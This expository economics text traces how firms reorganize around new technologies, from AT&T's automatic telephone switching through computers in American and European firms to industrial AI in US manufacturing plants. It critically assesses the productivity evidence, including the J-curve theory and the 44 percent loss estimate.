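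Connecting a call was a narrow task. In a large city, an operator saw a light on her switchboard, asked the caller for the number and usually passed the call to a second operator, who rang the other telephone and completed the connection. At busy times the first operator handled 200 to 300 calls an hour. She also timed each call, wrote the ticket used for billing and helped callers who did not know how to reach someone. AT&T had designed its telephones, directories, switching equipment and prices assuming an operator would be there.

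A telephone caller in a large city asked for an exchange by name and then gave four digits. Operators understood this easily, but callers could not enter a name on a dial that had only numbers. AT&T therefore printed letters beside the numbers, so that a caller could dial three characters for the exchange and then the four digits.

The company also had to issue new handsets and directories, rewire its exchanges or put up new buildings, and hire people to maintain the switches. It needed equipment to connect automatic exchanges with manual ones, and temporary operators to work until the changeover. The public learned to dial from newspapers, radio announcements and cinema previews, and some customers resented having to do this themselves. Automatic switching also replaced wages with capital costs, and AT&T needed regulators' approval to change its prices to match.

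The trouble might simply have been that one person's job combined several tasks. Feigenbaum and Gross doubt this, because AT&T was able to give the timing and billing to other staff once it automated. They put more weight on the links between switching and the rest of the business, which they represent in a model. Each activity in the company, such as billing, consists of its own task plus the switching of calls. Automating either part lowers the activity's cost by α/2, and the activity also saves β if both parts use the same kind of technology, because they then fit together. The cost of one unit of the activity is

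- 1 − β if both parts are manual,
- 1 − α/2 if only one part is automatic,
- 1 − α − β if both are automatic.

If α is 0.2 and β is 0.15 (invented numbers), these costs are 0.85, 0.90 and 0.65. Automating the switching alone makes the activity more expensive, as the new tool did in the earlier software example. Because switching is part of every activity, the mismatch raises costs throughout the company. AT&T can avoid the mismatch by automating everything, but it must then pay to change each activity, which may cost more than it saves. A better switch, with a higher α, makes either option more attractive.

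AT&T improved the switch as well as adapting the company to it. In its trials in the early 1900s, automatic equipment was neither better nor appreciably cheaper than operators, who by then gave fast and reliable service. The machines took about another decade to match the operators' speed and accuracy. Inferior machines therefore caused part of the delay in the first thirty years, but the archives do not show how much of it came from the difficulty of reorganizing.

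The evidence that exchanges reorganized once they automated is firmer. Feigenbaum and Gross searched more than 26,000 newspaper pages for reports of changeovers and combined them with census records from 1910 to 1940. They compared smaller cities before and after conversion with cities that had not converted. The number of women working as operators fell by 44 log points, or about 36 percent. Exchanges employed more clerks, mechanics, electrical engineers and managers, but fewer electricians. The remaining operators were about a year and a half older on average, which suggests that the calls still needing a person were the harder ones. These staffing changes show that replacing one task altered many other jobs, though they cannot prove that the links between tasks had caused the delay.

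### Large cities first

In 1917 AT&T began advising its regional companies to install automatic switches in large cities with several exchanges, where its engineers expected to need 70 to 80 percent fewer operators. Dial service reached 32 percent of its telephones by 1930 and 60 percent by 1940. The Depression and wartime copper shortages slowed the work, but these delays were too brief to explain why the change took decades.

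Feigenbaum and Gross attribute most of this later delay to the size of local markets. A network with Q subscribers has Q(Q − 1)/2 possible connections, so a network of 45,000 has more than a billion. If the cost of manual service rises in proportion to that number, a city with ten times as many subscribers costs about a hundred times as much to serve, and automation saves about a hundred times as much. In 1930 an AT&T official warned that if growth continued, the company would soon need most of the young women in American cities as operators.

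Larger cities generally converted earlier, which fits this account. By 1940, at least some telephones were on dial in 98 percent of the 50 largest cities in the sample, 31 percent of those ranked 101 to 500, and 7 percent of the smaller ones. Cities where more young women already had jobs did not convert sooner, so a general labor shortage does not seem to have determined the order.

The formula probably exaggerates how fast costs rose, since most subscribers never call each other. The American telephone industry employed 12.7 people per million calls in both 1907 and 1922, according to census figures that Feigenbaum and Gross reproduce. The number of telephones more than doubled over that period, and few exchanges were automatic in 1922. Those figures combine large cities with many small towns, so costs may still have risen steeply in the cities. The rule of size also had exceptions, since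 a few independent companies installed Strowger's switches early in small rural exchanges, where it was difficult to staff a switchboard around the clock.

Reorganization therefore explains much less than the full ninety-year delay. Once AT&T had worked out how to convert an exchange, it could repeat the procedure in city after city. Small towns then waited mainly because the equipment would not pay for itself there.

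### New firms or a changed firm

French cotton spinning reorganized mostly by replacing its mills. Badly built mills closed, and newcomers who had seen their owners' mistakes built better ones. AT&T had to convert a running business without interrupting service. Its position was more like that of an established company adopting AI than that of a startup.

Thousands of independent companies also entered the telephone industry after the original Bell patents expired in 1894, and some used automatic switches long before AT&T did. But a telephone is of little use if it cannot reach other telephones, and AT&T refused to connect its lines to many of its rivals. It bought others. It also learned from the independents, and in 1904 its engineers ran tests at independent automatic exchanges in Chicago, Dayton and other cities. AT&T's share of American telephones rose from 51 percent in 1907 to 79 percent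 in 1932, so new firms never replaced it the way new mills had replaced old ones in France.

AT&T did have one advantage over the mill owners. Juhász and colleagues point out that when firms can copy their competitors' discoveries, each has a reason to wait for someone else to experiment. AT&T owned most of the exchanges that would use what it learned, so it kept more of the benefit from its own trials.

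It's unclear whether competition would have made AT&T automate faster. Rivals could have forced it to cut costs sooner, but Feigenbaum and Gross think competition would more likely have slowed automation by dividing the market, since each company would have had fewer calls over which to spread the cost of a switch. Britain and Australia took as long as the United States. Both opened their first automatic exchanges in 1912, and Britain closed its last manual exchange in 1976 and Australia in 1991. But state postal services ran the telephones in both countries, so neither shows what competing firms would have done.

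The two routes also hurt different people. French owners lost the money they had put into badly designed mills, while in the United States much of the harm fell on the operators. Feigenbaum and Gross, in *Answering the Call of Automation*, followed individual women between censuses and found that those who had been operators when their city automated were more likely to be in lower-paying occupations or out of work a decade later. Young women who reached working age after automation were as likely to have jobs as those who came before them, because clerical and service work had grown.

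## Computers in American and European firms, 1987 to 2006

Economists have records of thousands of firms, in many industries, that bought much the same computer technology. They lack such records for cotton mills and telephone exchanges. They looked closely at the computer records because of a puzzle that the economist Robert Solow described in the *New York Times Book Review* in 1987: computers seemed to be everywhere, yet the figures on productivity showed no sign of them. *Return of the Solow Paradox?* (Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, 2014) quotes the passage, in which Solow also complained that productivity growth had slowed, even in Japan, during what everyone felt to be a technological revolution.

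According to figures that Bloom and colleagues cite, output per hour in the United States rose 1.3 percent a year from 1980 to 1995 and 2.2 percent a year from 1995 to 2006. In Europe, growth slowed from 2.3 to 1.4 percent a year over the same periods. Labor market reforms that brought less skilled Europeans into work may explain part of the slowdown, but most analysts thought that a substantial gap with the United States remained.

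Europe's productivity growth fell behind America's in industries that used a lot of information technology (IT), mainly wholesaling, retailing and finance, but roughly kept pace in industries that made computers and chips. America's gains in finance may have been illusory, as the later banking crisis suggested, but its gains in wholesaling and retailing were probably real. Computers cost about the same on both continents, so American wholesalers and retailers must have had some other advantage.

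### Teams, delegation and computers

Early research on individual firms had very little data. Two studies of the same 60 business units from the early 1980s found no sign that computers raised output. Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2002), in *Information Technology, Workplace Organization, and the Demand for Skilled Labor*, had much more detailed records of American firms and also asked how those firms organized their work. Their index of organization used six survey questions, three about teamwork, two about whether workers could decide the pace and methods of their own work, and one about employee involvement. Firms with high scores had self-managing teams, gave line workers broad jobs and let people far down the hierarchy make decisions.

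They tested in two ways whether computers and this kind of organization were complementary. First, they checked whether firms with more of one also tended to have more of the other, as one would expect if managers knew the two worked well together. Second, they checked whether a given amount of IT went with more output in firms that scored higher on the index. Both tests supported complementarity. They also found that new products and services belonged to the same cluster, and that firms with the whole cluster employed more skilled workers. In the working paper of the same name, Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt (1999) add that the managers they surveyed believed IT had increased the skill and autonomy their workers needed.

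The second test works only if some firms have the right organization and too few computers, or the reverse. Such firms were probably common, because computer prices were falling so fast that many firms must have been some way from their ideal amount of IT.

Neither test rules out selection, since a capable chief executive might buy computers early, trust employees with decisions and also choose better products. Reverse causation is possible too, since a firm with rising sales can afford both new equipment and experiments with teams.

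### Returns that grow with time

If firms need years to reorganize around computers, the gains should look small at first and larger later. Brynjolfsson and Hitt tested this in *Computing Productivity* (2003), using data on 527 large American firms from 1987 to 1994. They compared each firm's growth in computers with its growth in output. Over one year, the return was about normal for an investment of that cost. Over five to seven years, the contribution associated with computers was up to five times as large.

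Most computers become obsolete within a few years, so age alone can't explain why their measured effect on output was five times as large over seven years as over one. Brynjolfsson and Hitt concluded that firms had been making large, slow investments alongside their computers, such as in new routines and training, which conventional productivity calculations may leave out. Firms had to pay for those investments too, so the fivefold figure doesn't represent a fivefold profit. Errors in the data could also account for some of the increase. A miscount of a firm's computers can be larger than the true change over one year and hide its effect on output, but it matters much less over seven.

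Share prices can also help identify these unrecorded investments. If investors price a company by its future earnings, its market value should include its organization capital even though its accounts do not. Hitt, Yang and Brynjolfsson (2002), in *Intangible Assets*, found that each additional dollar of computers in a large American firm was associated with about ten dollars of additional market value, compared with about one dollar for ordinary capital. The computers themselves can't have been worth ten times their price, or firms would have bought more until the difference disappeared. More likely, a firm with a dollar of computers typically also had about nine dollars of other assets that did not appear on its balance sheet, such as new work practices.

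But those nine dollars are a residual, so they include anything else that raises share prices. Investors may have been too optimistic about companies that used a lot of technology, and successful companies may simply have bought more computers. In a conference discussion published as *Remarks* (Hall, Lev and colleagues, 2005), the economist Robert Hall also noted that the same calculation for 1980 would have valued companies' capital at only about half of what they had invested. Unless firms had accumulated a huge negative stock of know-how, share prices were an unreliable guide to hidden capital, at least in that year.

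### American owners in Britain

Comparisons within the United States could not explain why Europe had fallen behind. Bloom and colleagues considered whether American firms benefited from being in America, with its large market, tougher competition, lighter regulation and many graduates, or from being managed in a way that suited computers. To tell these explanations apart, they studied American multinationals in Europe. If the benefit came only from being in America, an American-owned shop or factory in Britain should get no more from its IT than one with, say, a German or Japanese owner.

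Their model is a production function, a formula that links a firm's output to its inputs. In slightly simplified notation it is

Q = A × O^ω × C^(α + σO) × L^(β − σO) × K^κ × M^μ.

Q is output, C is computers and other IT capital, L is labor, K is other capital and M is materials. O measures the management practices that might complement IT, and A covers everything else that makes a firm efficient. Each input's exponent is its output elasticity, the percentage by which output rises when the firm uses 1 percent more of that input. The elasticity for IT is α + σO, so a positive σ means IT adds more to output in firms with a higher O.

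The formula subtracts σO from labor's exponent, so that better management does not change what happens when a firm doubles all its inputs at once. This also makes the formula easy to estimate. After dividing by labor and taking logarithms, one gets

ln(Q/L) = α ln(C/L) + σO ln(C/L) + κ ln(K/L) + μ ln(M/L) + other terms.

The second term on the right is the important one, because it multiplies management by IT per worker. In this formula, these practices don't have to be good in themselves, because ω, which governs their direct effect, can be zero.

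The British statistical office had no data on management, so Bloom and colleagues first used ownership as a proxy for it. They had records for more than 11,000 establishments (workplaces such as shops and factories) from 1995 to 2003, excluding financial services. About 8 percent were American-owned, 31 percent belonged to other multinationals and the rest were purely domestic. In 2001, output per employee was 24 percent above the industry average in American-owned establishments and 15 percent above it in those of other multinationals. The gap in IT capital per employee was larger, at 52 percent above the industry average for American-owned establishments and 20 percent for those of other multinationals.

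Having more computers explained little of the American lead. After allowing for materials and other capital, Bloom and colleagues found that American-owned establishments led domestic ones by 3.2 percentage points more than other multinationals' establishments did. Allowing for the amount of IT as well reduced this gap by only about 0.2 points. The groups differed instead in how much output rose with IT. The table gives elasticities estimated by comparing each establishment only with itself in other years.

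| Owner | Industries that use IT intensively | Other industries |
|---|---|---|
| American multinational | 0.049 | 0.010 |
| Other multinational | 0.012 | 0.017 |
| Domestic firm | 0.012 | 0.016 |

In the first column, 10 percent more IT per employee was associated with about 0.5 percent more output per employee under American ownership and about 0.1 percent more under any other ownership. In the second column, the differences are too small to distinguish from zero, even though it covers almost twice as many records. The American advantage appeared in the same kinds of industry that had pulled ahead in the United States. The estimate was only slightly smaller in IT-intensive industries outside retailing and wholesaling, so those two industries alone did not produce the result.

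Bloom and colleagues used these figures to estimate roughly that better use of IT could explain about half of America's lead over Europe in productivity growth. IT capital per hour worked was growing by about 22 percent a year on both sides of the Atlantic. Multiplying that by the extra American elasticity of 0.037 gives about 0.8 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year in the industries that used IT intensively. Those industries had about half of all jobs, so the whole economy would gain about 0.4 points, compared with an American lead of at least 0.8 points. The estimate assumes that American firms had the same advantage at home as their subsidiaries had in Britain, which is plausible but can't be confirmed from the British data.

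### Better firms or better use of computers

In Britain, establishments owned by Japanese and other non-American multinationals from outside Europe got no more from IT than European-owned ones did. This suggests that distance doesn't explain the American advantage. American companies that open a branch across an ocean may be unusually good, since most other foreign owners were European and had less distance to overcome, but the same would be true of the Japanese companies.

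A multinational can also make a British subsidiary look more productive than it is by adjusting the prices at which its own branches trade with one another. If American firms had done this more than others, their materials and other capital would probably have looked unusually productive too, but only their IT did. The same reasoning makes it less likely that American firms simply charged higher prices. However, a firm that used IT to improve its service and charged more for it would still appear more productive, because the data record sales revenue, not physical output.

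Reverse causation is harder to deal with. An establishment having a good year may buy more computers, which would then appear to have caused the good year. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that no method fully solves this problem. Two statistical techniques designed to reduce it still gave a much higher elasticity for American owners, though with less precision. Their better argument is that, to explain the results, reverse causation would have to be specific to IT, to American owners and to the industries that use IT intensively. It is hard to see why a good year would lead an American-owned establishment to buy computers but not a Dutch-owned one.

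### What happened after takeovers

American companies could also have chosen to take over British establishments that were already good with computers. To check, Bloom and colleagues examined establishments in the IT-intensive industries that changed owners during the period. They estimated the elasticity of output with respect to IT in the three years before a takeover and the three years after it, leaving out the takeover year. Their estimates imply the following elasticities.

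| Buyer | Before takeover | After takeover |
|---|---|---|
| American multinational | 0.026 | 0.083 |
| Other multinational | 0.050 | 0.036 |
| Domestic firm | 0.094 | 0.029 |

Before the takeovers, the establishments that Americans bought benefited, if anything, less from their IT than the others, but afterwards they benefited more. A clear advantage appeared only in the second and third years after the takeover, which would make sense if the new owners needed time to reorganize. Bloom and colleagues suggest that American buyers may even have preferred badly managed establishments, because there was more to gain by turning them around, but the estimates are too imprecise to confirm this.

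The test supports the reorganization explanation, but the sample is small. There were only 261 records from before takeovers and 1,006 from after, because many mergers came at the very start of the period. The two columns therefore don't cover exactly the same workplaces. If the American buyers had made no difference, chance would produce a change this large about one time in ten. The fall from 0.094 to 0.029 under domestic buyers is also a sign that the estimates are noisy, since nobody has suggested that British owners made the workplaces they bought so much worse at using computers.

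The American buyers seem to have changed the establishments they acquired in Britain instead of closing the weak ones. They did not close significantly more establishments than other multinational buyers did. In American retailing, by contrast, research cited by Bloom and colleagues found that almost all growth in output per worker came from closing weak establishments, much as it had in French cotton spinning. The British results suggest that an existing workplace could improve its use of a technology within three years if it got new owners who already knew how to organize the work.

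### Promotion, rewards, hiring and firing

The British data show a difference associated with American ownership but don't explain it. Bloom and colleagues suspected the cause was people management, meaning how a firm hires, promotes, rewards and removes its staff. Their example of why this might matter for IT is American banking in the 1980s. Cash machines reduced the need for tellers, and personal computers let staff on the branch floor sell mortgages and insurance, which had been the manager's job. To benefit, a bank had to move people into different work, retrain some and let others go.

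In the summer of 2006, 51 interviewers telephoned managers at about 4,000 firms in Europe, the United States and Asia. They asked open questions, such as how the firm promoted its employees, and kept asking for examples until they could score actual practice from 1 to 5. The managers did not know they were being scored. A firm scored highly if it promoted people for ability and effort and not only for long service, rewarded good performance, worked hard to recruit talent, and either improved or dismissed poor performers. On average, American firms scored more than half a standard deviation above firms elsewhere, and the European subsidiaries of American multinationals also scored highly.

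Bloom and colleagues matched these scores to company accounts and computers per employee for 720 firms in seven European countries between 1999 and 2006. As in the British data, the elasticity of sales with respect to computers was higher for American multinationals than for domestic firms, this time by 0.179. All the estimates are larger than the British ones, mainly because few of the accounts recorded materials. When they added the management score and let it change the effect of computers, as in their formula, the estimate of σ was 0.140 and the extra American elasticity fell to 0.078, which was no longer distinguishable from zero.

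Having 10 percent more computers per employee was associated with about 1.4 percent more sales per employee in a domestic firm with an average score, and about 2.8 percent more in one whose score was a standard deviation higher. Firms with higher scores also had more computers per employee, as expected if the two are complementary. Other aspects of management, such as setting targets and monitoring production, had no significant effect on the returns to computers.

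These results suggest, but do not prove, that American firms got more from IT largely because of how they managed people. The remaining American advantage of 0.078 has a wide margin of error, so it could be zero or almost as large as before. When Bloom and colleagues compared each firm only with itself over time, σ was similar at 0.128 but only weakly significant. It fell to 0.099 when they also let the effect of computers vary with the share of graduates, so skilled staff may account for some of the apparent effect of management.

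The survey also measured management only once, at the end of the period, while the sales and computer figures went back to 1999. A firm that had already done well out of computers might therefore have become able to pay generous bonuses and recruit better people. Bloom and colleagues assume that management practices change slowly, and case studies support this. But if so, the management measure also picks up any other lasting trait of a well-run firm.

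Bresnahan and colleagues scored firms on teamwork and delegation, while this survey scored them on selective promotion and the removal of poor performers, so a firm could do well on one measure and badly on the other. Bloom and colleagues see a connection between the two sets of practices, because workers who are free to experiment may need stronger incentives to use that freedom well, and a firm that changes people's jobs must be able to move them. Still, the two studies share only the finding that the organization of work affects the return on IT, and they don't identify one set of practices that a firm should copy.

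One cannot entirely separate American management from the American environment. Bloom and colleagues attribute American firms' high management scores partly to strong competition at home, a large supply of graduates, lighter labor regulation and fewer family firms in which the eldest son takes over. Countries where employers could hire and dismiss more freely had much higher scores. American subsidiaries in Europe kept their practices under European labor laws, but the practices might never have developed there.

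### The missing gains in American manufacturing

By the early 2000s, many economists considered Solow's paradox solved. Acemoglu and colleagues reopened the question with data on 387 American manufacturing industries from 1980 to 2009. They ranked the industries by the share of their investment that went to computers and tracked how much faster output per worker grew in those near the top.

Excluding the industries that made computers, computer-intensive industries gained no more in output per worker than other industries over the whole period. They moved ahead by only a few percent in the late 1990s and lost that lead after 2001. With the computer-making industries included, an industry one standard deviation more computer-intensive than another gained about 10 percent in relative output per worker every decade, but almost all of this came from the computer makers.

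Computer spending might be a poor measure of IT in manufacturing, since much of a factory's IT is inside its machine tools and robots. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore also used government surveys from 1988 and 1993, which covered the use of 17 advanced manufacturing technologies in 120 industries. Output per worker grew faster in the 1980s and 1990s in industries that used more of these technologies, but again the advantage stopped growing at the end of the 1990s.

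In the 1990s, output in the IT-intensive industries fell relative to other industries, and output per worker rose only because employment fell even faster. This is surprising because a technology that lowers costs should allow an industry to cut its prices and sell more. The dollar value of sales, which doesn't depend on price statistics, fell too, so the drop in output probably wasn't an error caused by statisticians missing improvements in the products. Something other than IT, such as foreign competition, may have been shrinking these industries and closing their least productive plants, in which case the rise in output per worker would be weak evidence that computers raised productivity.

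Acemoglu and colleagues may have missed the gains from computers because they studied manufacturing, while the largest differences between America and Europe were in retailing and wholesaling. They acknowledge that the transformation may have happened outside manufacturing, though they cite earlier research in which the gains of the 1990s were not confined to services. Another possible explanation is that industry averages hide the firms that reorganized among the many that did not. This is less convincing here than it was for electricity, because if American management made computers productive, American factories should have had plenty of it and their industries should have shown clear gains.

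Computers may also have changed nearly every industry by a similar amount, in which case ranking industries by computer spending would reveal little. Acemoglu and colleagues had no measure of organization, so they could not check whether plants that had changed their work practices did better than those that had only bought equipment.

The end of the gains is easier to reconcile with the other evidence. Bloom and colleagues argue that the American surge depended on a rapid fall in IT prices after 1995, which most benefited firms already organized to use cheap computers. Prices fell more slowly after 2005, and American productivity growth began to return to its earlier rate.

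## AI in American manufacturing plants, 2017 to 2021

Firms that bought computers seemed to gain far more over seven years than over one, probably because they spent the early years on training and new routines. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, developed this idea into a theory of how a new general purpose technology distorts productivity statistics. National accounts treat most spending on organization capital, such as retraining staff, as a running cost, so they understate productivity while firms are building up that capital. Once firms start using it, the accounts overstate productivity, because they count the extra output but omit most of the organization capital that helped produce it. The J-curve is named for this dip and rise in measured productivity.

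Suppose, with invented numbers, that a firm's workers normally make goods worth 100 and that their labor also costs 100. In year 1, a tenth of them build an online ordering system instead of making goods. In year 2, everyone makes goods again, and the system adds 11 to output, a 10 percent return on the 10 spent on labor to build it. For simplicity, assume the system then wears out.

| | Before | Year 1 | Year 2 |
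|---|---|---|---|
| Goods | 100 | 90 | 111 |
| Value of system built | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Labor | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Value of system used up | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| Measured productivity | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.11 |
| Correct productivity | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Measured productivity is goods divided by labor. Correctly measured, productivity also counts the system as an output in the year workers build it and as an input in the year the firm uses it. This corrected figure stays constant, so the dip and the rise in measured productivity are both accounting errors.

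### The size of the error

For the whole economy, the theory gives the error in the growth of total factor productivity as

true growth − measured growth = hidden investment per recorded dollar × recorded investment's share of output × (growth of investment − growth of the capital stock).

Hidden investment means the training, redesign and similar work that accompanies spending on equipment or software. If firms make 3 dollars of hidden investment per recorded dollar, recorded investment is 2 percent of output, and investment grows by 20 percent a year while the capital stock grows by 5 percent, official figures understate productivity growth by 0.9 percentage points a year. Later, when investment grows more slowly than the capital stock, the figures overstate productivity growth. When the two grow at the same rate, the error disappears, however much firms spend on training. In the first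 version of their paper, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) thought that investment and capital stock were growing at close to the same rate for research and development, because companies had invested in it steadily for decades.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated hidden investment from share prices, much as earlier research on computers had done. In the published version, they found that American total factor productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9 percent higher than official figures showed, once they allowed for the hidden investment that accompanied computer hardware and software. This error in the level of productivity built up over decades, and most of it has little to do with AI. The estimate also depends on investors having valued companies correctly.

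The 2018 version contains only a rough calculation for AI. The American economy grew about half a percentage point a year more slowly from 2010 to 2017 than from 2000 to 2007, a shortfall of about $107 billion in 2017. A 2016 estimate put companies' recorded investment in AI at $26 billion to $39 billion. To explain the shortfall, hidden investment would have had to be 2.7 to 4.1 times that amount. Brynjolfsson and colleagues considered that plausible for 2017, but not for the earlier years of the slowdown, when firms were spending far less on AI.

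By early 2026 Brynjolfsson thought the upswing had begun. *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reports his estimate that American productivity grew by about 2.7 percent in 2025, nearly double the average of the previous decade. Brynjolfsson called this the start of a "harvest phase", but said it would take several more periods of growth to confirm a trend. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, saw no sign of AI in the economic data and was unsure whether a J-curve would ever appear. Data on individual plants are more useful than national figures, which can't easily settle the matter because the theory is compatible with slow growth while firms invest and fast growth afterwards.

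### A real fall in performance

The firm in the example lost nothing in year 1, because it exchanged goods for a system of equal value. But a firm can also lose output without getting anything in return, for instance when new scheduling software sends parts to a machine that isn't ready for them. If the example firm's goods had fallen to 85, its correct productivity would have been 0.95, and better accounting could not have removed the loss. So the productivity J-curve can also reflect a real fall in a firm's performance, followed by a recovery.

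McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, looked for real losses of this sort. They helped the Census Bureau write questions about AI for a mandatory 2021 survey of manufacturing plants, and analyzed about 28,500 responses. The average plant was 29 years old and had about 170 employees. To study a longer period, they also used a separate set of about 55,000 manufacturing firms that had reported their AI use in 2017. Both surveys came before generative AI, so the results concern older systems, such as software trained to spot defects in camera images or predict when a machine will fail.

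The 2021 survey asked plant managers whether they used AI in six activities, including quality control, maintenance and sales forecasting, and whether they used technologies such as machine vision and AI-enabled robots. About 23 percent of plants used some AI, but on average plants relied on it for only about 8 percent of their production. McElheran and colleagues combined the answers into an index and report most results for an increase of one standard deviation, a measure of the typical spread between plants. Since most plants used no AI, one standard deviation is a large increase for a plant that is just starting.

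Plants that already used statistical forecasting and cloud computing tended to use more AI, as did plants that closely monitored production and set clear targets. Plants that promoted people for performance and quickly removed poor performers used slightly less. This is surprising because earlier research found that European firms that managed people this way had more computers and got more out of them.

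### A small loss in the simple comparison

Plants with more AI produced more, mainly because they were larger. McElheran and colleagues therefore compared plants with similar workforces, machinery, management, age and other digital technology. Among these, a plant with an AI index one standard deviation higher had 1.33 percent lower total factor productivity but about the same output per worker. The productivity loss appeared only when the comparison accounted for buildings and machinery, so plants that used more AI had more equipment per worker.

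A loss this small could be entirely an accounting error like the one in the example if a few employees in each plant were installing systems and retraining their colleagues. The true loss would be larger if well-run plants were more likely to use AI, because their other strengths would hide part of it. However, plants that had been more productive in 2019 were no more likely to use AI in 2021, and *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that prior productivity does not predict use. This makes it less likely that the simple comparison hides a very large loss in the typical plant.

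### Where the 44 percent comes from

McElheran and colleagues used an instrumental variable to deal with selection. The survey asked managers what had prevented or delayed their use of AI. About 43 percent named cost, 28 percent the lack of a suitable use and 12 percent a lack of AI expertise at the plant. The instrument is whether a manager did not name a lack of expertise. The reasoning is that AI skills make AI easier to adopt but have little to do with how well a plant otherwise makes its products. Most of the managers had been in their jobs for more than five years, so few firms would have hired them for their knowledge of AI.

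Plants whose managers did not cite a lack of expertise had an AI index 0.083 standard deviations higher than the others, and their output per worker was about 6 percent lower (0.064 in logarithms). If AI caused that whole difference, one standard deviation more AI would lower output per worker by 0.064 ÷ 0.083, or about 0.77 in logarithms, a loss of 54 percent. The same method gives a 44 percent loss in total factor productivity, with a margin of error from about 13 to 65 percent, and a loss of about $11 million in profit per plant, as much as the average plant earned.

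An earlier version of the paper put the productivity loss at about 60 percentage points, and MIT Sloan's *The ‘productivity paradox’ of AI adoption in manufacturing firms* repeats that figure. The later version gives the loss as 0.587 in logarithms, which converts to 44 percent. The 60-point figure is probably the same estimate without the conversion.

McElheran and colleagues' estimate that AI cut productivity by 44 percent applies to marginal adopters, not to the typical user, because an instrument can reveal the effect only on plants whose decision it changed. Marginal adopters used AI heavily only because expertise was no obstacle. Some other plants expected so much from AI that they would have hired experts if they had none, and others would not have used it even with experts on staff. Marginal adopters made up about 3 percent of the sample. Compared with the average plant, they were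 42 percent more likely to belong to a firm with several plants, but 60 percent less likely to be highly digitized and about half as likely to share a site with headquarters. They may therefore have had poor data for training AI and little help from senior managers, which would make them unusually likely to struggle.

### Whether the instrument is convincing

The method divides by 0.083, so it multiplies any flaw in the instrument by about twelve. If plants that complained about expertise were 2 percent more productive for some unrelated reason, that difference alone would create a false loss of about 21 percent.

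Managers who named a lack of expertise as the obstacle could well run better plants than those who saw no use for AI. They may have studied AI seriously enough to know what their plants would need, while the others may never have looked into it. The shares naming each answer also add up to almost exactly 100 percent, so managers apparently gave only their main reason. If so, a plant with no AI experts would not be counted as lacking expertise if its manager named cost. Causation might also run the other way, because a plant that already used AI in 2021 had probably acquired the necessary skills by then.

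In one of several checks, McElheran and colleagues tested whether a reported lack of AI expertise was a sign of general incompetence. The plants that reported it were more productive than the others, so incompetence cannot explain the result. This check does not rule out the opposite problem, that the managers who complained were more capable. The researchers also replaced the instrument with a different answer to the same question, that the plant already used AI widely. They found no loss with this measure, which shows that the question does not automatically produce one. It also suggests that the heaviest users were not losing much.

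The study's best check uses plants where the instrument should have no effect on AI use. Job shops, which make small custom orders, have too little repetition for AI to learn from, and firms with a single plant often lack the scale to justify it. In both groups, managers' answers about expertise did not predict AI use, so they should not predict productivity either, unless something other than AI connects the two. The differences in output per worker were small, at about 2 percent and 1 percent. But the margins of error are wide enough to include the 6 percent found in the full sample, so the check is encouraging but not conclusive.

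The instrument therefore provides some evidence of a loss among marginal adopters, but the 44 percent figure is too fragile to use as a measure of AI's effect on a factory. The simpler comparisons, which show losses of 1 or 2 percent, are a better guide to the average effect.

### Unfinished goods and lapsed routines

The same method gives estimates that when a plant used more AI, its stocks of half-finished goods grew, its number of industrial robots rose by about half, and its employment fell by about 43 percent. The sizes of these changes are as doubtful as the 44 percent, but their directions help show whether the losses were real. Half-finished goods accumulate when one stage of production gets out of step with the next. An accounting error would not cause that buildup. The extra robots suggest that plants were changing physical production as well as adding software.

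The losses were concentrated in plants at least 25 years old. McElheran and colleagues found that one cause was the loss of some management routines. At older plants that used more AI, fewer production workers reviewed performance figures or knew the plant's targets. Such routines matter because workers on the line notice many problems first. At one car plant, workers wrote problems on whiteboards so that engineers and managers could deal with them. A plant that relies on software for monitoring and drops these routines may lose knowledge that the software does not have. Wages and employment also fell at the older plants, so some workers with this knowledge may have left.

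This would be a real loss, because the plant is using up organization capital instead of building it. It is the reverse of what happened at MacroMed, where old habits persisted and held back the new machines. A firm that reorganizes has to work out which old practices the new technology still needs.

McElheran and colleagues calculate that the lapsed routines explain roughly half of the productivity loss at older plants. They divide a loss of 32 percent, implied by the effect of management on productivity in a field experiment in India, by the total loss of 68 percent. But percentage losses compound, so their ratio does not give the share. In logarithms, which can be added, the same figures give about a third, as McElheran and colleagues reported in their April 2025 version.

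Plants that made a few products in a continuous flow seem to have lost less than other plants, though the estimate for them is imprecise. Their production is steady and predictable, which suits a technology that learns from past data.

Plants that did not use AI had about 40 percent higher output per worker if other plants in the same firm used more of it. McElheran and colleagues suggest that knowledge gained from AI at one plant helped the others. Firms might also have moved orders to the plants without AI while the AI-using plants were in difficulty, in which case part of the loss at the AI-using plants was output transferred within the firm.

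### Which firms recovered

The analysis of 55,000 firms does not depend on the instrument. McElheran and colleagues assumed that almost no manufacturer used AI in 2012, then compared each firm's results in 2017 with its own results in 2012. For each additional standard deviation of AI use, sales fell by 2.6 percent and total factor productivity by 1.9 percent relative to other firms. This comparison removes the effect of lasting differences in quality between firms, but a firm whose sales were already falling might have adopted AI as a remedy.

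Early users of AI began to grow faster, on average, between 2017 and 2021. One standard deviation more AI use in 2017 was associated with 0.8 percent more growth in employment, 0.5 percent more in revenue and 0.3 percent more in labor productivity over those years. The productivity gain is small compared with the earlier loss of 1.9 percent. The two figures measure productivity differently, so they are not strictly comparable, but they give little reason to think that the average early user had made up its loss by 2021.

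The effect of AI differed greatly with a firm's age. The table shows the approximate effect of one standard deviation more AI at firms of different ages, calculated from the published estimates.

| Age of firm | Total factor productivity, 2012 to 2017 | Labor productivity, 2017 to 2021 | Revenue, 2017 to 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | +3.0% | +1.1% | +1.9% |
| 10 years | +0.8% | +0.8% | +1.2% |
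| 25 years | −2.0% | +0.3% | +0.4% |
| 50 years | −4.0% | 0.0% | −0.2% |

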